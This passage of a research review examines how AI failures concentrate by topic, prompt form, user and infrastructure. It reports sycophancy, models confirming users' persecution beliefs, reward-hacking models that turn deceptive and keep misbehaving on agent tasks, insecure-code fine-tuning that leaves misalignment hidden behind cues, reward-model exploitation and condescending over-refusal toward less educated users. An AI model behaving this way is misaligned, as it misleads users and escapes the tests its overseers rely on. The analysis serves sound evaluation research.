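Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they account for 0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09, or about a third, of all sycophantic conversations. Anthropic doesn't give spirituality's share of conversations in its main results, but spirituality produced fewer sycophantic conversations than relationships, so its share must have been less than about 8%. If it was 2%, spirituality contributed about 8% of the sycophantic conversations.

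Anthropic chose to work on relationships first, which makes sense for reducing the total number of sycophantic replies. But someone who only asks about spirituality faces the 38% rate, however few others ask about it. Sycophancy also occurs outside these subjects. When relationships are excluded, the rate is still about 7%, and about two thirds of the cases remain.

Anthropic also found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude, and in 9% of those without pushback. (These figures imply an overall rate of about 10%, slightly above the reported 9%.) Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains. Anthropic gives this as part of the reason for the high rate of sycophancy on relationships. But if pushback had the same effect on every topic, the extra six points of pushback would add only about half a percentage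 point of sycophancy, and the gap between relationships and the rest is about 18 points. Either pushback has a far stronger effect in relationship conversations, or something else about them matters more, such as Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel.

The grader was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of its verdicts by hand, on conversations that users had agreed to share. Its errors could distort the comparison between topics in either direction. If it catches 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others, an observed rate of 9% would mean a true rate of about 5%, and an observed 38% would mean about 44%, so the real gap would be larger than reported. But if it still catches 80% and mislabels respect for a user's faith as flattery, wrongly flagging 30% of the honest conversations about spirituality, the true rate there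 would be about 16%. Checking a few hundred verdicts by hand in each topic would show which case is closer to the truth.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also found differences between topics, using a different measure: how often 17 models reversed a stance. The pooled rate was 39% on education, 32% on relationships and the workplace, 13% on health and 7% on the environment. The paper suggests that models hold firm on widely shared norms and give way when a question sounds like a matter of personal preference. Rates varied even more between models than between topics, from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B.

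Differences in question difficulty don't fully explain why some topics draw more sycophancy than others. When *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared topics at the same level of difficulty, questions about people, the arts and sports still drew more sycophancy than other subjects, most clearly when the questions were easy. Difficulty may still explain some of the variation, because a model that doesn't know an answer has less reason to resist a user's opinion.

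Comparing rates across these studies is risky. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours, including agreeing with a user's politics, dropping a correct answer and approving of what a user has done. A topic can rank high on one of these and low on another. Relationships rank near the top in both Anthropic's results and the study of 17 models, which is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one measure.

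Some evidence also suggests that sycophancy on different topics has a common source. Anthropic trained later models on invented conversations about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on that subject, and it was less sycophantic in other domains too. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to this training alone.

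### How training can confine misbehaviour to some contexts

The clustering above might come from the tasks and topics themselves. Training experiments show that a model can also learn to misbehave only in some contexts, and that safety training can accidentally produce this pattern.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of models that had learned to reward hack during training and had become more deceptive and destructive in general. The models then received standard safety training, which rewards good replies to chat prompts. Afterwards, they no longer misbehaved on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on agent tasks. The chat tests missed it because their prompts were similar to those used in the safety training.

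Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the pattern on a small scale. They started from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Models fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice and praise extremists in conversations unrelated to code. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training on them afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained in these ways with eight standard questions, then changed the prompts to resemble the bad training data.

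| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% (question about a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% (answer formatted as code) |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% (answer formatted as code) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% (question framed as class material) |
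| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% (answer formatted as code) |

Their explanation is that fine-tuning on bad data both shifts the model's behaviour in general and ties bad behaviour to features of the training prompts. When the data mixes insecure code with harmless chat, a model that misbehaves only on prompts that look like code fits all of the data, whereas one that misbehaves everywhere fits only the code. The harmless examples therefore suppress the general shift without necessarily removing the link to code. The last row of the table shows that later training can greatly weaken this link but doesn't remove it completely.

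A larger test won't detect the misalignment if none of its prompts contain the cue. The GPT-4o model trained on the code mixture would have a misalignment rate near zero on a thousand standard prompts or a million. If 1% of real prompts asked for answers formatted as code, they would add about 0.2 percentage points to the model's average misalignment rate in use. But a developer whose product always asks for that format would get misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

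The misbehaviour clusters by the form of the prompt, so reporting results by topic would not help either. Once the cue is present, the misbehaviour appears across many subjects, including ones unrelated to the training data. A test that covers every subject in ordinary English could miss it entirely.

The cues can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. When models trained without a countermeasure were asked their name in a distinctive format from the training data, 31% of replies contained "Hitler". The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that explains the odd behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. They used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting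 models almost never gave the name Hitler unless the test prompt included that instruction, in which case they did so nearly every time. Some also did so under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", perhaps because the two instructions share several words.

These experiments all used deliberately bad data and small amounts of training on models that are now old. They show that the mechanism can work, but provide little evidence of how often it affects the models people use. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that ordinary training produces similar links. Developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own accidental style. A model may learn to respond to the style. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer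 was 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues suggest that something in the form of the question triggers a habit of contradicting the user.

They found such prompts with an automated search, so the number of failures they collected can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use. They also reworded each prompt in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to every version. Most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of the replies, only slightly less often than with the original wording. These prompts lie in small regions of high failure probability, like the fraction 2/7 in the arithmetic experiment, and a user who rewords one may still get the same kind of failure.

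### Misbehaviour that spreads across contexts

Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changes behaviour on many others, is evidence that dishonesty can spread widely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured this spread by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and testing them for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data, so the results show only what spread to other subjects.

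Control models for 12 of the 13 datasets, trained on the same prompts but with harmless answers, showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the test questions alone can't explain the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have quite different profiles across the eight behaviours, so the overall rate doesn't show whether a model has become more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other way.

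A model's misaligned behaviour can spread across many topics and still be concentrated in some of them. In the original insecure-code experiment, as Dubiński and colleagues recount it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary prompts and 65% of prompts that evoked coding. An evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would have found the problem but underestimated its rate on coding-related prompts by more than two-thirds.

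## Do some users meet far more failures than others?

People bring the same voice, work and settings to an AI system day after day, so failures that cluster on certain inputs also cluster on certain people. The measured gaps between groups of speakers or writers are mostly less than threefold, but personality settings and server faults have produced much larger ones. Companies rarely publish how many failures each user meets, so those numbers are mostly unknown.

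### Speech, dialect and education

Speech recognition offers the best measurements, because researchers often know who is speaking and can compare the output with a human transcript. The standard measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

S is the number of wrong words, I the number of added words, D the number of missing words, and N the number of words the person said.

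*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four commercial systems on recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. The choice of system mattered at least as much as the speaker's group. Amazon's highest error rate was 13%, for Mexican Americans, and the other three systems all had higher error rates than that even for white speakers.

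Some expected gaps don't appear consistently. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which covers models that transcribe individual speech sounds, reports similar error rates for men and women in three datasets. The effect of age varied by dataset.

The average for a group can also hide large differences within it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging in 2020 and called it hidden stratification. In one of their examples, a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the usual treatment. Those patients most need the diagnosis.

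Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, found a similar pattern among people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They used six commercial services to transcribe interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it. The average word error rate was 7% for people without aphasia, and ranged from 11.7% for those with the mildest type to 30.5% for those with the most severe. OpenAI's Whisper ranked third of the six services on the mildest type and last on the most severe. Only 12 people had the most severe type, and the transcripts date from October 2023, so the ranking may no longer hold.

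What counts as an error also depends on the user. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia how they wanted their speech transcribed, and all six preferred a version without stutters, fillers and repetitions. Whisper did better than Amazon's service on speakers with aphasia when the scoring kept these in, but worse when it removed them.

### Invented text in Whisper transcripts

Word error rate counts a misheard word and an invented word the same way. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for invented phrases. In spring 2023, they ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper twice. They then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the person had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in the first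 run and one about egg wash in the second.

The transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%, contained confirmed invented text. About 38% of these transcripts included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. People with aphasia supplied 41% of the recordings and 49% of the failures, so failures were only mildly concentrated in this group. However, the method misses any invention that was the same in both runs. Those are the most repeatable failures, and a speaker couldn't detect them by running the recording again.

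Pauses explain part of the gap. Silence or background noise made up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 15% of the recordings of other speakers. That difference alone raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, according to Koenecke and colleagues' regression. Aphasia raises the odds by a further 44% when pauses and other factors are equal, but this estimate could be due to chance.

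Whisper later improved. In December 2023, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings, nine of them from people with aphasia. That group's share of the failures had risen from 49% to 75% while the total fell by 94%. Twelve cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show how the average error rate can fall while the remaining errors become more unequally distributed. Five competing companies' services produced no comparable inventions on the same recordings, but the comparison favours them because Koenecke and colleagues had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

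Later work suggests that developers can fix much of the problem once they know about it. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a retrained version of Whisper, invented no harmful text on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had identified. It got stuck repeating words on ten of them, but a simple filter removed the repetitions. However, at least one later official version of Whisper still had the problem. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of clips containing no speech. People whose recordings include long silences may therefore get far more invented text than an average over ordinary speech suggests.

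### What a language model knows about the user

A language model can also respond differently to the same question when the prompt describes the person asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of the person asking, and the biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin.

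All three models were less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. On the science questions, only Claude's accuracy clearly dropped for less educated users. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed outside the user's experience in a small village. The other two models refused these users no more often than other users.

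These models are now old, and the biographies of less educated users were invented and sometimes close to caricature. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a memory feature can carry such details from one conversation to the next. If a newer model had the same weakness, someone who mentioned their background once could get worse answers in every later conversation.

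### Personal conversations and personas

How people use a system may matter more than who they are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, or that the user was handing moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on four levels from none to severe.

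The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that family members or government agencies were persecuting them. The rate for all three kinds of problem, including moderate cases, was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, which kept the overall average low. A person who uses Claude only for programming therefore faces a much lower rate than someone who often asks about their marriage. Conversations about relationships also had a high rate in Anthropic's study of sycophancy.

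Problems were also more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. Part of this link comes from the scoring, because a conversation counts as severe for personal decisions if the user hands over many of them, which is also what makes a user dependent. The severe rate is also reported more precisely than the grading justifies. The grader was within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but the severe rate counts only the top level, so an error of one level can change it.

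Descriptions of severe cases often mention dozens or even hundreds of exchanges. In most groups of conversations that could distort beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on, with the user seeking confirmation and building on each answer. This fits the idea that long conversations make the problem worse, but they also offer more chances for something to go wrong, and people with elaborate false beliefs may talk for longer.

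A setting that the user chooses once can have a much larger effect. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company traced a habit its models had developed of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it:

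(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

These are shares of responses, not of people. If Nerdy users each sent about as many messages as other users, roughly 2.5% of users received two thirds of the goblin mentions.

The habit came from training, in which OpenAI had rewarded the model for sounding nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. As mentions rose under the Nerdy instructions, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without them. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

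A stray mention of a goblin is harmless, but the same process could tie a more serious fault to a personality setting. Users who chose that setting would then encounter the fault repeatedly across their conversations.

### When the service sends the same people to faulty servers

Two people who send the same prompt to the same model can also get different failure rates because of how the company runs the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. From 5 August 2025, the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A load-balancing change on 29 August made it more common, and the share reached 16% on 31 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the 16% figure is for the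 worst hour.

During the incident, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, and asking again in the same conversation was unlikely to help.

The share of requests affected and the share of users affected are linked by a simple formula:

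share of users affected = r × n ÷ k

Here r is the share of requests that go wrong, n is the average number of requests per user, and k is the average number of bad requests per affected user. Suppose that every user sends 100 requests and 0.8% of all requests go wrong. The share of users affected could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%:

| How the bad requests are distributed | Users affected | Bad requests per affected user |
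|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per user | 80% | 1 |
| Independently at random | 55% | 1.4 |
| In whole sessions of 20 requests | 3.9% | 20 |
| All on the same users | 0.8% | 100 |

For the same number of bad requests, sticky routing affects fewer people but exposes each of them to many more failures. Most users then notice nothing wrong while a few find the system badly broken, so conflicting accounts of its reliability can both be accurate.

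Anthropic's figure of 30% counts a user with one misrouted message the same as a user with a whole day of them, so it doesn't show how badly the typical affected user fared. Even without stickiness, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message after about 45 messages at the August rate of 0.8%, or after two at the peak rate. A misrouted message also didn't necessarily produce a bad answer.

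Exposure also depended on where people bought access. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, about a ninetieth of the overall peak. It stayed below 0.0004%, or four requests in a million, on Google's cloud service.

During the same period, an error in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a retry was more likely to help than it was with sticky routing.

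Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a fault that also depended on users' working habits. A change in March was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it deleted the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A programmer who finished each session in one sitting would never trigger the fault, while one who left sessions open over lunch could trigger it every day. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing it, partly because it occurred only in these stale sessions. The company fixed it after about two weeks but didn't say what share of users it had affected.

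Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such faults because they vary the prompts but not the server or the age of the session. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

### Why counts per user are scarce

The main missing evidence is a count of how many users had no failures, one failure or dozens. Privacy is a large part of the reason. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the same people kept having conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these a day, or about 2.3 million over 30 days. That could mean 2.3 million people having one each, or the same 76,000 people having one every day. The rate per conversation is identical, but the second case would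 be more worrying for the people involved, since false beliefs can build up with repetition.

Privacy rules also slowed the response to the 2025 faults. Anthropic's engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made it harder to find examples and reproduce the errors.

Users' own reports can't fill this gap, because users complain about the failures they recognise and miss some of the ones that mislead them most. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were much lower when users regretted acting on Claude's advice, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

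A company could count failures for each account internally and publish only the totals, such as how many accounts had more than ten. This would not reveal any conversations, but the company would have to link each person's conversations together, which itself reduces privacy. A high count may only reflect heavy use. At the same 1% failure rate, someone who sends 1,000 requests can expect ten failures, while someone who sends ten will probably see none. An automated judge that misreads one kind of conversation would also flag the same people repeatedly.

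Public data avoid part of the privacy problem. Transluce could trace so much of the severe monitor evasion to one user because those coding sessions came from a public dataset. But open-source developers who share their sessions may work differently from other users, and people in distress are unlikely to publish their conversations.

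## Is the severity of errors heavy-tailed in the strict sense?

The evidence so far doesn't show that the severity of language models' errors is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Most tests score severity on a scale with a maximum, so the scores can't have such a tail. Models with similar error rates differ in how many severe errors they make, but this difference doesn't require a heavy tail.

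### How the standard test works

The standard test uses only the largest values. An analyst gives each output a severity score S and chooses a high threshold u, often one that only the top 1% or 5% of scores exceed. The analyst then fits a curve to the amounts by which those scores exceed it. Under broad conditions, the excesses roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like:

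P(S − u > y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ). The scale σ, which has the same units as severity, stretches or shrinks the curve, and the tail index ξ sets its shape. A positive index means a heavy tail that thins like a power of y, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative index means that severity has a maximum, at u + σ/|ξ|. The table gives the chance of an excess larger than y when σ is 1.

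| Excess over the threshold | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0 | ξ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 44% | 37% | 25% |
| More than 5 | 8.2% | 0.67% | 0 |
| More than 10 | 2.8% | 0.0045% | 0 |

The curves differ much less near the threshold than far above it, so an analyst needs many extreme values to tell them apart. An index of zero also doesn't rule out a heavy tail, because some distributions with that index, such as the lognormal, thin more slowly than any exponential, though faster than any power law.

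Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, tested the method on a problem where they could check the result. They trained a small neural network to price put options, contracts that let the holder sell a stock at a fixed price. A slower calculation gives the correct price, so they could measure each error in money. With 100,000 contracts in a test set, the fitted curve matched the true frequency of large errors down to about one in 10,000, but was unreliable for rarer errors. The terms of the contracts varied only within fixed limits, so the errors had a maximum and the true index couldn't be positive. The usual estimation methods often violate this constraint, so Junike and Oesting had to devise one that satisfies it.

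### Severity slopes in 21 models

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 questions on eight subjects to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Other language models scored each answer in steps of 0.5, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a major fabrication such as an invented statute. A wrong year for a major event scores 2. Wang then summarised each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

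log₁₀ N(m) = a − b · m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of m or more. If the slope b is 1, N(m) falls tenfold with each extra point of severity, and if b is 0.5, it falls about threefold. A lower slope means severe errors are more common relative to mild ones.

In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the error rates were within five percentage points but the 95% confidence intervals for the slopes didn't overlap. That count uses what Wang calls human-consensus scoring. Scoring by the language-model judges alone gave 31 pairs. However, the earthquake formula is an exponential, so if it holds, two models with different slopes both have light tails. The 85 pairs are then not evidence either way on whether severity is heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

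Wang fitted five kinds of distribution to each model's errors to study the shape of the tail. An exponential fitted best for four models, a stretched exponential for 13 and a power law with a cutoff for four. No model followed a pure power law. Wang counts the tails of the 17 non-exponential models as thinning more slowly than an exponential, but acknowledges that a scale with only eight possible error scores can't support a strict claim about heavy tails.

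Even the looser claim is doubtful, because the tail of a stretched exponential can also thin faster than that of an ordinary one. If the tail of the errors thinned more slowly than an exponential, the slope would flatten as Wang raised the cutoff to leave out mild errors. Wang reports slopes at cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 for 14 of the models, and all 14 slopes are steeper at the higher cutoff. The judges rarely used half-point scores, which may explain part of the steepening.

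The cutoff also affects comparisons between models. In Wang's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, and Wang's table of raw counts shows errors of 3 or above at practically the same rate in both, 4,261 and 4,260 per million questions. Their slopes of 0.655 and 1.122 suggest that DeepSeek makes more of the severe errors, but an automatic rule chose a separate cutoff for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope covers all of its errors, while Ministral's covers only those of 2.5 or above. With all its errors included, Ministral's slope is 0.534, which is flatter than DeepSeek's.

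Some differences remain when every model has the same cutoff. On the judges' scores, 38 pairs had clearly different slopes at a cutoff of 2, and 27 did at 2.5. At a cutoff of 3, which leaves few errors to fit, only two pairs did.

One of Wang's findings changed sign with the cutoff. Among the 14 models that use all their parameters for every word, the correlation between model size and steepness of slope was −0.56 under the automatic rule, meaning larger models had flatter slopes, but +0.84 with a cutoff of 1.5 for every model. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but more of their remaining severe errors are catastrophic. The automatic rule may also be part of the cause, because it included all the errors of two of the largest models but only the more severe errors of the rest, and slopes are flatter when they include mild errors.

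Forecasts based on the slopes also failed. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict how many errors of severity 3 or above each model would make on hard ones. The forecast was within a factor of 1.5 for four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. Harder questions made errors of every severity more common, which can't be predicted from a slope. The kind of error also changes with severity. In a sample that people rated, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to retrieve a fact and none were fabrications, whereas 39% of the most severe were fabrications. How often a model gets a date slightly wrong may therefore be a poor guide to how often it invents a court case.

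### Toxicity scores under rules fixed in advance

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index could separate models that look alike on simpler measures. Four open-weight models each continued 30,000 passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing offensive output. A program called Detoxify estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that each continuation was toxic.

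Zhou set the rules before the full runs. A pair of models qualified only if they had nearly the same average score and nearly the same average over their worst 10% of outputs (a form of conditional value at risk). Each model also needed at least 500 scores above the threshold, a good fit to the generalised Pareto distribution, and a tail index that stayed stable at nearby thresholds. The two models' tail indices had to differ by more than 0.10, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

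The rule on sample size prevented the first false discovery. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97. But the fit used only the top 5% of scores, which left 100. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot data had passed the test of fit, so passing that test doesn't make up for a small sample.

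The full runs then seemed to show very heavy tails, with indices from 0.91 to 1.21. An index of 1 or more implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. Three of the four models failed the test of fit. Mistral-Nemo's estimated index fell from 1.21 to −1.01 when the threshold moved from the top 5% to the top 1%, because many of its scores were clustered just below 1.

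Zhou replaced each score s with log(s/(1 − s)), which has no maximum and spreads out the scores near 1. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. With a threshold at the top 1%, all four models now passed the test of fit, and their indices lay between −0.18 and 0, which no longer indicates a heavy tail.

When the threshold for the transformed scores was set at the top 3%, the indices of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139. The pair met every requirement except stability, because Qwen's index changed too much at nearby thresholds for the difference to qualify.

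Zhou concludes that the tail index added nothing to the simpler measures in this setting, but the evidence for that is weak. Only Qwen and Llama were similar enough to compare. At the final threshold, the top 1%, their indices differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10. Zhou chose this threshold after seeing the data, and it leaves only 300 of the 30,000 scores, fewer than the 500 the rules require.

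### How many prompts a comparison needs

Zhou gives a formula for the smallest number of scores above the threshold, n, that each model needs:

n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

Δ is the difference in tail index that the analyst wants to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For tails close to exponential (ξ near 0) and a Δ of 0.10, n is about 1,570. If the threshold keeps the top 5%, reaching that n takes about 31,400 prompts per model, far more than the hundreds or thousands in a typical test set.

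Halving the difference to 0.05 quadruples the number of prompts needed, to about 125,600. Keeping the difference at 0.10 but moving the threshold to the top 1% multiplies the original number by five, to about 157,000. These are minimums for a simple statistical test. In simulations with about 1,500 scores above the threshold, a true difference of 0.10 met Zhou's stricter criteria only about 46% of the time. The rate reached 80% only when the true difference was about 0.15.

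### Why a score with a maximum can't settle the question

If the severity scale has a maximum, testing more prompts wouldn't show that severity is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because no score can exceed the maximum. A positive index on such a scale can at most describe how scores behave before they get close to the maximum.

Transforming the scores into amounts of harm doesn't settle the question either, because the scores only rank errors and the choice of transformation can determine the answer. If each extra point on Wang's scale meant ten times as much harm, errors with a slope of 1 would become exponentially rarer as the score rose, but their harm would follow a power law up to the top of the scale. If each point instead added a fixed amount of harm, the harm from the same errors would have a light tail.

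Incident records have the same problem. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses about 1,500 incidents from an MIT database and treats the severity ratings as ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

Detoxify's score is the probability that a text is toxic, so it may not measure how severe the toxicity is. Zhou quotes three continuations with nearly identical scores close to 1: a violent threat in a story, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument between passengers. The light tail that Zhou found after the transformation therefore describes the classifier's confidence, and the harm could be distributed quite differently.

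A score without a maximum can be just as unsuitable. Zhou also scored the continuations by how improbable their words were under another language model. The generalised Pareto distribution did not fit these scores for any of the four models. Extreme examples included stray computer code and odd formatting instructions, which were unusual but not harmful.

### Errors in the models that guide training

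The strict definition matters most in a result about training. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. The reward is an output's true quality plus some error. To keep the language model from exploiting the errors, developers penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this change by the KL divergence, which is zero when the trained and original models give every output the same probability.

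*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero and no improvement in true quality.

The proof moves a small probability, c/t, onto outputs with rewards above some high level t. This raises the average reward by about c or more, since a share c/t of outputs now earns more than t. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

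(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

where P is the probability under the original model. Take c = 1. If the rewards follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, the cost is about 0.05 at t = 100 and 0.001 at t = 10,000, so it vanishes as t grows. If they follow an exponential with a mean of 1, the cost is about 0.95 at t = 100 and stays close to 1 after that. With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the penalty does work, but Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't independent.

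They also examined two reward models. Starling 7B's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, which means a light tail. It was unclear whether its rewards for 30,000 random strings had a heavy tail. These results are only indirect evidence about errors because they measure rewards.

Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They call a reward "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The same standard would be reasonable for other measures of severity, provided the range is wide.

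A later experiment suggests that training can make the tail heavier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small model to find strings that a reward model overrates. Under the usual KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and a separate reward model's scores for the same outputs rose and then fell. But an exponential tail is also heavier than a normal one, so this result doesn't establish a heavy tail in the strict sense.

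"Heavy" can also mean something different in this literature. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated a tail index from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found that it varied widely between prompts. But the rewards in that paper have a maximum of 1, and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum. In the strict sense, a heavy tail has extreme values that are rare but very large.

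### Losses in money and counts of severe errors

Financial losses avoid the problem of arbitrary points, and they have no obvious maximum. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see "signs of thickening tails", citing a progression from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This suggests that the worst incidents are getting worse, but estimating a tail index would require a large set of comparable losses. They also report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could cause many losses at once. Zhou's formula assumes independent cases, so it would underestimate how much data such losses require.

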